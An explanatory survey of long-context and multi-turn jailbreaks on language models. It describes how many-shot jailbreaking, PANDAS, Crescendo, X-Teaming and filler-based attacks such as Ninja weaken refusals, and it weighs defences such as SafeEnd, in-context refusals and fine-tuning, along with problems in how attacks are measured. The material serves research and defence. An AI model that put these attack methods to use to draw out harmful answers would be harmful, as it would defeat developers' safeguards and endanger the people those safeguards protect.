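# Long-context and multi-turn attacks on language models beyond many-shot jailbreaking

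## How the contents of a prompt can weaken a model's refusals

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Long-context and multi-turn attacks are jailbreaks, or close relatives of them, that work through the material surrounding a request: examples placed before it, earlier turns of the conversation, documents the assistant opens, or facts it has stored about its user. The model may reliably refuse the same request when it arrives alone. The simplest case is many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Researchers have fitted an equation to this attack.

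### What the model receives

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each new token depends on the text already in the context window, which is the stretch of text the model can take into account at once. In a plain chat, the window holds a system prompt with the operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's messages and the model's replies in order. Each message or reply is a turn. When an assistant with tools searches the web or opens an email, the software around the model copies the result into the window, and a memory feature adds stored facts from earlier conversations. Labels mark the source of each part, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, and any part of it can affect what comes next.

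*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that context windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million, enough for several novels.

Refusals come from safety training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests, with or without giving a reason. This training uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own replies and the better ones are rewarded. Safety training makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful question rather than installing a rule that the model looks up, so other text in the context window can make a different continuation more likely.

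One way a prompt can weaken a model's refusals is through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). If a prompt lists five English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a sixth English word, the model will probably continue in French. Models usually do better at the task when the prompt contains more examples.

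### Many-shot jailbreaking

A demonstration is a question and answer placed in the prompt as an example of how the assistant behaves. Anil and colleagues took a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, and had it write hundreds of demonstrations in which an assistant answers harmful questions. They shuffled these, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the target model, added the harmful question they wanted answered at the end, and sent everything as one query. The target model had given none of the answers in the dialogue. The plain version of the attack required a programming interface, because the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude.ai applications did not let users insert an invented dialogue history.

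The main target was Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. This is the percentage of its answers that counted as harmful, for four kinds of harmful question, in the measurements of Anil and colleagues:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
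| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

With eight demonstrations the attack almost never worked, so tests using only short prompts would have suggested that the model was safe against it. At 205 demonstrations, a prompt of nearly 70,000 tokens, the rate of harmful responses was still rising. Whether length alone contributes, without any harmful examples, is a separate question. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B were also vulnerable on an easier test of yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits. With more than 128 demonstrations, they all gave the malign answer almost every time.

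The demonstrations had to be varied, but they did not have to match the final question. For a target question about deception, examples from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones, while examples of discrimination alone failed. An attacker who lacks the information he wants can therefore still fill the prompt with harmful answers on other subjects.

Success rates are a blunt instrument when they sit near zero, so the same team also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, a number that is large when the answer is improbable and falls towards zero as the answer becomes certain. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law in the number of demonstrations n:

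−log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the quantity falls as demonstrations accumulate, and K is a floor below which it never goes. Some invented numbers make the behaviour easier to see. Let C be 8, α be one half and K be zero, so that the right-hand side is 8 divided by the square root of n. With 4 demonstrations that gives 4, and the probability is e^(−4), about 2%. With 64 it gives 1, hence 37%. With 256 it gives 0.5, hence 61%. No special number of examples switches the attack on. (These are not success rates. They concern one specific harmful answer, and the law describes an average of logarithms, so the percentages stand for a typical question.)

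Where K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. C sets the line's height, called the intercept, and α sets its slope. An attacker can overcome a increase in C by using more demonstrations. If further training doubles C in the invented example from 8 to 16, the probability with 4 demonstrations drops from 2% to 0.03%, but the attacker can restore every earlier probability with four times as many demonstrations. Reaching 37% then takes 256 demonstrations instead of 64, and reaching 61% takes 1,024 instead of 256. Halving α to one quarter while C stays at 8 would do far more, since reaching 37% would then take 4,096 demonstrations. With α at zero, extra demonstrations would gain the attacker nothing. Raising K would also work, because a K of 3 would hold the probability below 5% however many demonstrations the attacker used.

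Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced the weaker kind of improvement, raising the intercept without reducing α. They then trained on the attack itself, rewarding or supplying harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested the fine-tuned model with up to thirty. The intercept rose again, but α hardly changed. The model was less likely to comply at the outset but still learned from the demonstrations about as fast as before. They acknowledged that a high enough intercept might protect a product with a short context window. But they also showed that adding a second, unrelated jailbreak to each demonstration makes the attack work with fewer demonstrations, which offsets some of the gain from training.

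Contrary to the 2024 finding, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on many-shot attacks paired with proper refusals substantially flattens the slope. Its full defence also strips any user and assistant labels out of the user's text before the model receives it. The 2024 finding is therefore best taken as a result about the training tested in that paper, which left open the possibility that a different kind of fine-tuning might succeed.

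The reason for the curve's shape is less certain. Power laws of the same form described how the base model underlying Claude 2.0 learned from examples on six harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from harmful demonstrations, as they do from examples on many tasks. Both findings fit the idea that many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning from harmful examples, but similar curves do not prove a shared mechanism. If the mechanism is shared, removing the vulnerability could damage the in-context learning that users rely on. This is part of the appeal of the defence in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which leaves the model unchanged and adds one example of refusal to the prompt.

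### Attack success rate, and why the numbers do not travel

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge, either a person or a model, decides that the answer is harmful. In the table above, the judge was Claude 2.0 again, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples. It matched the human labels on 98% of 2,000 answers.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the answers are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translates the answers back. They put 50 requests to each of three small open models. Under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack scored 96.0%. When a second language model scored the same attack by how specific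 and convincing the answers were, it scored 2.7%. Much of the gap seems to come from answers that only translated the request back into English, as 31 of one model's 50 answers did. The 2.7% figure can't be taken as the true rate either, because nobody had checked that judge against human labels for this task.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead when its mistakes fall unevenly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

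measured rate = TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r)

where r is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One system comes out at 0.46 and the other at 0.60. The arithmetic requires only that the judge catch 76% of successes and miscount 16% of failures on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. A reader would conclude that the first system was safer, and it is not. Chouldechova and colleagues add that jailbreak studies rarely report how well the judge performs on each target model separately.

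An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Many papers count a harmful request as a success if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that chance is about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 392. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize, in which one attack scored 89% by picking the best of 392 answers and its rival scored 31% with a single answer. They also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model with a reputation for safety. They sent each request 50 times at a setting that makes answers very random, and the success rate was 83%.

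Nguyen and colleagues got a milder version of the same result at an ordinary setting. They tried each request 100 times, and for half of the requests, Llama 2 gave at least one answer that their stricter judge counted as harmful. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request again.

A limit on turns has a similar effect in conversations. In *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful if the judge's score reaches a threshold at any turn within a fixed number of turns. Under this definition, allowing more turns can raise the success rate but cannot lower it, regardless of how good the attack is.

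The choice of target model may matter most. By the stricter judge of Nguyen and colleagues, a prompt with twenty harmful demonstrations succeeded on 0% of requests against Llama 2, 2% against Qwen3-8B and 44% against Vicuna-7B. Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests without any attack, so more than half of its 44% may not be due to the demonstrations.

For these reasons, a rate of 80% in one paper and 40% in another does not show which attack is stronger. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap* and chose not to compute a pooled figure across incompatible outcomes. The trustworthy comparisons are those within a single study that changes one thing and keeps the requests, model, judge and number of tries fixed.

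### Three questions to ask of any attack

In many-shot jailbreaking, the user writes the hostile text, and a provider loses nothing by refusing the request. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for an innocent user, so a flat refusal fails the person the defence should protect. Even when nobody has written anything hostile, a true stored fact about a user can change how a model treats a later request.

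A many-shot prompt is complete before the model receives any of it, but an adaptive attacker chooses each move after reading the model's last response and can drop an approach that has failed. The formula for repeated tries assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts, so it may not describe an adaptive one. A defence that stops a fixed set of prompts may also fail against an attacker who can rewrite them.

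Whether harmful intent is visible can depend on the observation scope, which is how much a monitor sees at once. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels: one turn, one session (a continuous conversation or agent run with its own history), and several linked sessions. They also separate the monitor from the judge. The judge is part of the experiment and is given the attacker's goal, while the monitor has to work in the deployed system without that information.

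Many-shot jailbreaking looks like a conversation of several hundred turns, but it all arrives in one message, so Li and colleagues exclude fabricated dialogues from their survey. A monitor that checks single turns receives the whole attack but still has to detect it. The long series of user and assistant labels would give the attack away, but it is easy to disguise. When Anil and colleagues swapped, translated or replaced the labels, the attack still worked and seemed, if anything, more effective. When a conversation moves towards its goal in small steps, each message can look harmless, and the intent shows only in the session as a whole. If an attacker spreads the parts of a task over separate sessions, even a complete record of one session may contain nothing objectionable.

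## A defence that adds one refusal example to the prompt

If examples of compliance can weaken a model's refusals, a defender can try adding an example that pairs a harmful question with a refusal. Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, adds one such example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant apologises, declines and tells the user to follow security guidelines. SafeEnd uses the same example for every model, attack and request. The example comes from earlier work in which several of the same researchers used a single training example to repair the refusals of fine-tuned models.

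SafeEnd places this pair at the end of the prompt, after the user's question. The model therefore receives the attacker's demonstrations, then the harmful question, then an unrelated question with its refusal. The defence doesn't change the model's weights, so a provider can apply it even to a model it can access only through an API.

### What the defence achieved

Chen and colleagues tested four attacks. Two use harmful demonstrations. The first is plain many-shot jailbreaking, and the second is a stronger variant from *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) that inserts praise from the user between demonstrations, includes cases where the assistant refuses and then gives in, and picks topics to suit the final question. The other two attacks are conversations. Crescendo moves towards a harmful request in small steps, and X-Teaming uses attacking models that change their plan as the target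 responds. Chen and colleagues took the requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections, and used LlamaGuard-3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, as the judge.

These are the attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent, without and with the defence:

| Model | Many-shot | PANDAS | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 4.2 | 68.0 → 4.5 | 77.0 → 0.0 | 60.0 → 0.0 |
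| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 → 3.5 | 44.0 → 3.8 | 48.8 → 0.0 | 42.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 → 4.5 | 10.5 → 4.7 | 46.0 → 0.0 | 89.3 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 → 4.2 | 10.8 → 4.5 | 57.0 → 0.0 | 36.4 → 0.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, Chen and colleagues report an average of 76.7% without the defence and 2.8% with it, across all four attacks and both collections. The eight defended figures in their table, however, average 2.3%. With MTSA and MUSE, two methods that retrain the model for safety in long conversations, the averages were 33.3% and 30.3%.

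The defence worked much better when the refusal demonstration came at the end. Many-shot attacks on HarmBench succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the attacker's demonstrations, and 4.2% with it at the end. Lengthening the attack from 32 to 256 demonstrations did not weaken the defence. This is encouraging, because a defence that only raised the starting level of the power law should begin to fail as demonstrations accumulate. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure the probability of a harmful answer, so it is unclear whether SafeEnd changes the slope or the floor of that curve.

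The defence affected ordinary use very little. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its average over seven tests of ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama's rate of wrong refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, compared with 28.0% after MUSE training. The largest relative change was on OKTest, another set of harmless questions, where Qwen's refusals doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about a twentieth of a second to a query with 64 demonstrations.

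### How firm the figures are

The undefended rates in the table above may be mislabelled. Chen and colleagues label the table's results as a 32-demonstration setting, but their section on longer attacks reports that Qwen's rate rises from 22.0% at 32 demonstrations to 39.5% with more, and that Llama's rate peaks at 63.5% with 64. The simplest explanation is that the table gives each model's highest rate across all lengths. If so, SafeEnd lowers Qwen's rate at 32 demonstrations from 22.0%, which is still a large reduction but considerably smaller than the table implies.

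Ma and colleagues ran plain many-shot attacks on the same two open models as Chen and colleagues, with the same judge, but got much lower success rates. On AdvBench, the rate for Qwen never exceeded 11.0% with up to 128 demonstrations, even though a request counted as a success if any of three tries worked. Chen and colleagues report 43.5%. For Llama, Ma and colleagues report 45.0% and Chen and colleagues 74.8%.

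The result on HarmBench is also hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not specify whether they used the whole collection. Ma and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 26.0% of HarmBench requests with no demonstrations in the prompt. They trace the high rates on HarmBench to copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the collection and which most models fulfil. If Chen and colleagues used the whole collection, a defended rate of 4.2% means that SafeEnd went beyond restoring the model's usual refusals and also blocked requests it would normally grant. If they left out the copyright requests, the result is more plausible.

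Some of the gap between the two groups may come from how they wrote their demonstrations. In the SafeEnd experiments, every harmful question opens with "How can I" and every harmful answer is a bulleted list. This regular pattern could strengthen the attack, but it could also help the defence, because the defender's question opens with the same three words. Chen and colleagues do not report a test with attack demonstrations in mixed styles, which would help to settle this.

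The prompts were also short for a long-context attack. With the defence added, they averaged 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o, whereas Anil and colleagues' longest prompts had nearly 70,000.

### The drift inside the model

Chen and colleagues derived their defence from a theory about many-shot jailbreaking. The theory is based on measurements of a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The team recorded the activations at the last token of a harmful question while adding more and more harmful demonstrations before it.

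To make the movement visible, the researchers first gave the model harmful and harmless prompts on their own and used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the activations varied most. Harmful and harmless prompts fall in different regions of a plot with these directions as axes. After one demonstration, the harmful question was still among the harmful prompts, and the model refused it. After 16, it was on the harmless side. Its positions after 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations lay in between, in order. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both showed this pattern.

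The plot does not establish that the model stops refusing because it no longer represents the question as harmful. Chen and colleagues report no run with the same number of harmless demonstrations, so some of the drift may come from putting any question-and-answer text before the question. They also did not shift the activations back to see whether refusals returned, which would have tested whether the drift causes the model to stop refusing.

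The question had already crossed to the harmless side of the plot by 16 demonstrations, but when Ma and colleagues used 16 demonstrations on AdvBench, only about 16% of requests succeeded against Llama and 7% against Qwen. Their prompts were different, so this only suggests that a question can land on the harmless side of such a plot while the model still refuses most of the time.

The content of the demonstrations does affect behaviour on at least some models. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the number of harmless and harmful questions the assistant had answered in the prompt before a final harmful request. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding answered harmless questions made the model less likely to comply with the final request. On OLMo-3.1-32B they had no significant effect, and on GPT-OSS-20B they made compliance slightly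 more likely. A general habit of answering every question therefore does not fully explain the attack on Llama.

### The prompt as a form of training

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning. An attacker with access to the weights could train the model on N harmful answers, and each training step would slightly change the weights to make one of these answers more probable. In their view, a prompt containing the same N answers has nearly the same effect, but only while the model is processing that prompt. Earlier theoretical work gives the idea some support by showing that simplified versions of attention layers, which move information between tokens, can carry out updates resembling training steps.

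Two equations carry the argument. The first concerns the weight matrix W that processes the output of an attention layer. Let A be that output when the model receives the question alone, and ΔA the change that the demonstrations make to it. Chen and colleagues absorb the context one token at a time, but for the context as a whole their formula amounts to

W′ = W + (W·ΔA)·Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

Multiplying W′ by A gives W·A + W·ΔA, which equals W·(A + ΔA). Adding the demonstrations to the prompt therefore has the same effect as replacing W with W′, because W′ applied to the question alone gives exactly the same result as W applied to the question with its demonstrations.

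The algebra is correct, but it holds for any context, including a cake recipe or random characters, so it doesn't show that harmful demonstrations shift the weights in the direction that training on harmful answers would. The correction also contains A, which depends on the question, so each question gets a different W′, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for all questions.

The link to harmful training has to come from the second equation, which gives the shift in the question's activations Z(x):

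shift in Z(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ

Lᵢ is the loss on demonstration i, which is high when the model assigns the harmful answer in that demonstration a low probability. The gradients (∇) describe how Z and Lᵢ respond to small changes in the weights, and η is the size of the training step. The formula adds up the effects of taking one small training step on each demonstration and divides by N.

Chen and colleagues reach this equation by defining the activations under a many-shot prompt as the activations after such a training step, then simplifying on the assumption that the step is small. The definition already assumes the equivalence they set out to prove. The derivation therefore shows only that a small training step would move the activations in a certain direction. One could test fairly directly whether the prompt moves them in the same direction by fine-tuning a copy of the model on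 the demonstrations and comparing the two shifts, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

The division by N creates another problem. If each demonstration contributes the same push g, the sum is N·g, and the shift after the division is η·g, whether the prompt has 4 demonstrations or 400. More demonstrations may make the average less noisy, but they do not make it larger, so the theory fails to explain the growth with N that it was supposed to explain. Letting η grow with N would assume that growth instead of explaining it.

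Anil and colleagues had offered a simpler model in which growth comes out naturally. They imagine one attention component that collects information from the demonstrations and passes it to the final question. It spreads its attention equally over n demonstrations, with the rest going to a marker at the start of the text. The demonstrations together then receive a share of

n / (n + c)

where c depends on how strongly the starting marker attracts attention. If c is 16, the share is 6% with one demonstration, 50% with 16 and 75% with 48, so the influence of the demonstrations rises steeply at first and then levels off. With some further assumptions, this leads to a power law with an exponent of 1 when all the demonstrations are identical and ½ when they vary. Anil and colleagues left the testing of this model to future work, so it is hardly better supported than the fine-tuning account. It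 does show that the attack could strengthen with length without any implicit training.

### Why the end of the prompt matters

The theory has a more basic problem with SafeEnd itself. Chen and colleagues write the total shift in the question's activations as the harmful shift plus a safe shift from the refusal demonstration. But models of this kind use causal attention, in which a token cannot draw on later ones. The refusal demonstration comes after the question, so it cannot change the question's activations.

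The added refusal example can affect the reply, because the model draws on everything before the reply when it begins to answer, and the most recent exchange is now a refusal. The defence can work this way, but the explanation then has to be about the tokens where the reply begins. Chen and colleagues report no measurements of activations at those tokens, or at any others, with the defence in place.

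In the paper's test of positions, the refusal demonstration worked best at the end of the prompt, where the proposed mechanism is impossible because the demonstration comes after the question and cannot change its activations. It did much less at the start or in the middle, where it comes before the question and can change them.

A sum also doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so if a prompt's effect were the total of small updates, one refusal should count for about the same wherever it stood. Chen and colleagues argue that a single refusal can outweigh many harmful answers because safety training has gathered refusals into a small region of the model's internal space, which gives a refusal example an unusually strong and focused effect. But that reasoning applies equally to a refusal at the start, where the effect was a fall of 5.5 percentage points. The averaging model of Anil and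 colleagues also can't explain the result without an extra assumption, because with 32 harmful demonstrations and c at 16, one added refusal would get about 2% of the attention.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a rival theory in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They describe the model as if it were inferring what kind of text it is continuing, with each demonstration multiplying the odds of one kind against another. The effect should therefore grow with the number of demonstrations, and a single refusal could weigh heavily if an assistant that answers everything would almost never produce one. But multiplying the odds gives the same result in any order, so this theory, like the others, cannot explain SafeEnd unless it gives more weight to recent text.

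### Refusal examples at the start of the prompt

Earlier researchers put refusal demonstrations at the start of the prompt, a method called in-context defence. Anil and colleagues tested it by placing 20 harmful questions, with Claude 2.0's own refusals, before a prompt of 205 harmful demonstrations. This lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54% for requests involving deception. They considered adding more refusals as the attack grew longer, but thought a defence that had to grow with the attack would be impractical.

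Ma and colleagues tested two versions of the defence on Llama-3.1-8B. With refusal examples from the original work on in-context defence, a plain many-shot attack succeeded 48% of the time at 64 demonstrations, the same as without the defence, and 46% at 128, compared with 42% without it. With refusal examples from their own set of questions, the rates were 52% and 48%, both higher than without the defence. They used only 50 requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points and gaps this small mean little. The effect was clearer for their stronger attack with eight demonstrations, where the second version raised the success rate from 18% to 32%. Their explanation is that a refusal followed by many compliant answers resembles one component of their attack, in which the assistant refuses at first and then gives in.

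These results agree with the 58.0% that Chen and colleagues measured when they put SafeEnd's pair at the start of the prompt. Three groups, one working with Claude 2.0 and two with Llama-3.1-8B, found that refusal demonstrations before a long attack do little. This is probably the best-supported finding in this area.

Anil and colleagues also tried a warning with no refusal example. They put a paragraph before the prompt, cautioning the model that the coming question might be a trick, and a one-sentence reminder after it. Attack success on the deception requests fell from 61% to 2%. So perhaps SafeEnd works mainly because its example comes last, and a short reminder there would do as well as a question and a refusal. Chen and colleagues did not test such a reminder. They also did not try a harmless question and answer in the same place, which would show whether the refusal matters or whether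 any interruption between the attack and the reply is enough.

### How the model comes to answer at all

A refusal normally ends the assistant's turn. SafeEnd has to get the model to answer the earlier question after the refusal, but the paper does not explain how. The defender might put the refusal pair into the user's message as ordinary text, or might insert it as a real exchange and then ask the model for one more reply. In the second case, the model could easily repeat the refusal or respond to the question about security checks. LlamaGuard-3 would label either reply safe, and the attack would count as a failure.

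The tests of ordinary ability are evidence against the worst version of this worry, because a model that had lost track of the user's question could not score 77.8 on mathematics problems. Assuming that Chen and colleagues arranged the prompt in the same way for those tests, the model can still keep track of a harmless question. It might still copy the nearby refusal when the question is harmful. That would be acceptable to a provider, but the refusal would come more from copying than from a restored ability to recognise harm.

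### The zeros for Crescendo and X-Teaming

With SafeEnd, Crescendo and X-Teaming succeed on 0.0% of requests, across all four models and both collections of requests. The demonstration attacks, for which Chen and colleagues developed their theory, still succeed on between 3.5% and 4.9%. Yet they list attacks based on subtle shifts of intent and on adaptive interaction among the limits of their work, which fairly describes Crescendo and X-Teaming.

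The two statements don't strictly conflict, since the stated limits apply to the theory and the zeros to the defence. A defence can work for reasons its designers didn't have in mind. But its success then doesn't support the theory, and without a theory there is less reason to expect the same result against a new attack.

The zeros are also odd because even a good judge wrongly flags a few harmless answers, so the measured rate is usually slightly above zero even when the true rate is zero. Sixteen exact zeros suggest that the defended models gave very uniform replies, such as short stock refusals, which no judge would mistake for harmful text. The last message in an escalation attack often depends on earlier turns, for instance by asking for more about "that". An unrelated exchange between this message and the reply could break the connection and leave a refusal as the most recent text for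 the model to continue, which may explain the uniform replies.

Chen and colleagues do not say whether the attackers conversed with the defended model from the first turn, or whether the conversations were recorded with an undefended model and the refusal pair was added before the last reply. The difference matters because an adaptive attacker cannot react to the defence in a recorded conversation. Chen and colleagues also apply the label "32-shot" to these two attacks, although they consist of turns and contain no demonstrations to count.

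### Choosing the example to fit the attack

SafeEnd uses the same refusal example for every prompt. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group, found that fixed examples transfer poorly to new attacks. The paper used a jailbreak called Skeleton Key as the new attack. A fixed set of refusal demonstrations lowered the attack's average success rate across three models from 53.4% to 40.6%, but raised it from 42.9% to 48.0% on one of them, Qwen.

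Refusals of requests in the same style as the attack worked much better, and four of them brought the average below 10%. The method therefore keeps a large store of refusal demonstrations, searches it for those most similar to the incoming prompt, and puts these before the user's question. For two of the three attacks tested, adding 8 to 16 examples for a new attack to a store of up to 50,000 was enough for the search to find them almost every time. Someone has to identify the new attack first, but the method's designers say a model that refuses reliably can then generate the refusals, with minimal human checking. The experiments also involved jailbreaks that rewrite or disguise a request, so they don't show how well matched examples at the start would work against hundreds of harmful ones.

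The operator's own instructions can also interfere with the defence. Wang and colleagues added a few examples to two kinds of safety instruction and ran six single-prompt jailbreaks. The examples raised the share of safe answers by 2.0% on average when the instruction gave the model the role of a safe assistant, but lowered it by 6.6% on average, and by 21.2% in the worst case, when the instruction set the model the task of producing safe answers. Wang and colleagues think that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. However, their formula for lost attention depends only on length, so it would apply equally to both kinds of instruction. A refusal demonstration tested under one system prompt therefore needs another test under a different one.

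### Training the model instead

The alternative is to change the model's weights. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply, and others were ordinary chats and pattern-learning tasks, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. The training attacks had 8 to 65 demonstrations, while Anil and colleagues had used at most ten. This difference may be one reason Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result.

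On three of four test sets, harmful answers no longer became more probable as demonstrations accumulated, and on the fourth they did so at about half the earlier rate. With 48 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model almost never gave an inappropriate answer, and it also refused fewer harmless requests than before. Removing the genuine user and assistant labels from the user's text, so that the attacker had to invent substitutes, was enough to stop the attack on three of the sets without any other defence. This is surprising because Anil and colleagues found that changing the labels did not weaken the attack on Claude 2.0, and it may be a property of the smaller model.

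For the fourth set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They find this reassuring because they take the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. Ma and colleagues give the same model's window as 128,000 tokens, which would fit the attack four times over.

SafeEnd takes almost no effort to try, and its results extend to 256 demonstrations. The fine-tuning study gives better evidence about what changed, because it measured the probability of harmful answers as the attack grew longer. A provider with access to the weights could use both methods.

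### Attackers who know about the defence

None of the SafeEnd experiments involved tools, stored memories, facts about a user, or an attacker who knew that a refusal would follow every question. X-Teaming adapts to the target's replies, but its designers did not build it to get around this defence. Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive adversaries.

The defence seems vulnerable because the refusal pair is fixed and public. An attacker could write demonstrations in which a similar refusal regularly comes before compliance, making the defender's text part of the pattern. PANDAS already contains something similar and had a success rate of no more than 4.9%, but Ma and colleagues designed it a year earlier, against models without SafeEnd. As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a replication of the defence or an attack on it.

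## Long prompts that contain no harmful examples

SafeEnd counters examples of compliance with an example of refusal. But researchers have also weakened refusals with long prompts that contain no harmful examples, only essays, textbook-style passages or meaningless words. If length alone could weaken refusals, any assistant that reads long documents would become less safe as its context window filled, even without an attacker.

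### Changing what fills the prompt

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim about the effect of prompt length. The team tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts filled with up to 128,000 tokens of various material. Each prompt opened with an instruction, continued with the filler and ended with one of 50 harmful questions, chosen because models refused them when asked without filler. GPT-4o judged the responses.

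Kim and colleagues varied the density of examples by filling 128,000 tokens with 128 long harmful demonstrations, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Against Llama-3.1-70B, these succeeded 88%, 85% and 80% of the time, so using sixteen times as many examples changed the success rate by only eight percentage points. They conclude that length matters more than the number of examples. But at about 8,000 tokens, the long, medium and short demonstrations succeeded 6%, 2% and 68% of the time, and at full length all three scored 0% against the two smaller Llama models in the main comparison.

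They also found no consistent advantage for any topic, or for mixing topics, whereas Anil and colleagues found that examples needed to be varied. Their results don't rule out an effect of topic, however. At full length, the rate for Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 43% with examples of discrimination to 100% with examples of crime. Discrimination was also the topic that failed on its own in the earlier study.

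Then they changed the harmfulness and format of the filler. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-70B, in per cent, which started from about 3% with no filler:

| Approximate tokens of filler | Harmful questions and answers | Harmless questions and answers | Essays | Dummy Latin text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 4 | 90 | 21 | 47 |
| 8,000 | 2 | 45 | 91 | 56 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 1 | 47 | 28 |
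| 64,000 | 4 | 0 | 17 | 29 |
| 128,000 | 85 | 33 | 15 | 95 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that length is the primary factor. At 128,000 tokens, the rate was 15% with essays and 95% with dummy Latin. Essays worked best at 8,000 tokens and lost most of their effect after that. A single harmless question and answer, around 250 tokens, raised the rate from 3% to 83%, which can't be an effect of a long prompt. Kim and colleagues also write that harmless examples work better than harmful ones on Llama models at every length, but for this model the harmful ones worked better from 32,000 tokens onwards.

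A larger problem is that these experiments don't isolate the effect of length, because every prompt opened with an instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. They therefore measure how filler changes a model's resistance to that instruction, which is itself a jailbreak. With an ordinary instruction, Kim and colleagues report results only for harmful demonstrations, which reached 78% on Llama-3.1-70B at full length. Adding filler also moves the jailbreak instruction further from the question. The instruction may have less effect at a distance, which would help to explain why the results in most columns dip in the middle.

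One side result bears on the power law for many-shot jailbreaking. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers became steadily more probable as the number of demonstrations grew, but the attack success rate stayed near zero at most lengths. Kim and colleagues point out that models tend to predict text better with more preceding context, so a rising probability does not by itself show that refusals are failing.

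### Harmless text after a plain request

A cleaner test of harmless filler leaves out the hostile instruction. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, called Ninja. A program selects up to five keywords from a harmful request, and a model writes educational passages about them until the text reaches a chosen length. The passages must not contain the answer. The attacker states the request openly before the passages and presents it as a question about them.

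Ninja raised the attack success rate on 80 HarmBench requests from 23.7% to 58.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23% to 29% (about five requests) for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Mistral-7B, which already complied with 58% of the requests, the rate fell to 54.5%. In the same comparison, many-shot jailbreaking did worse than Ninja on the three open models but much better on Gemini, where it reached 50%.

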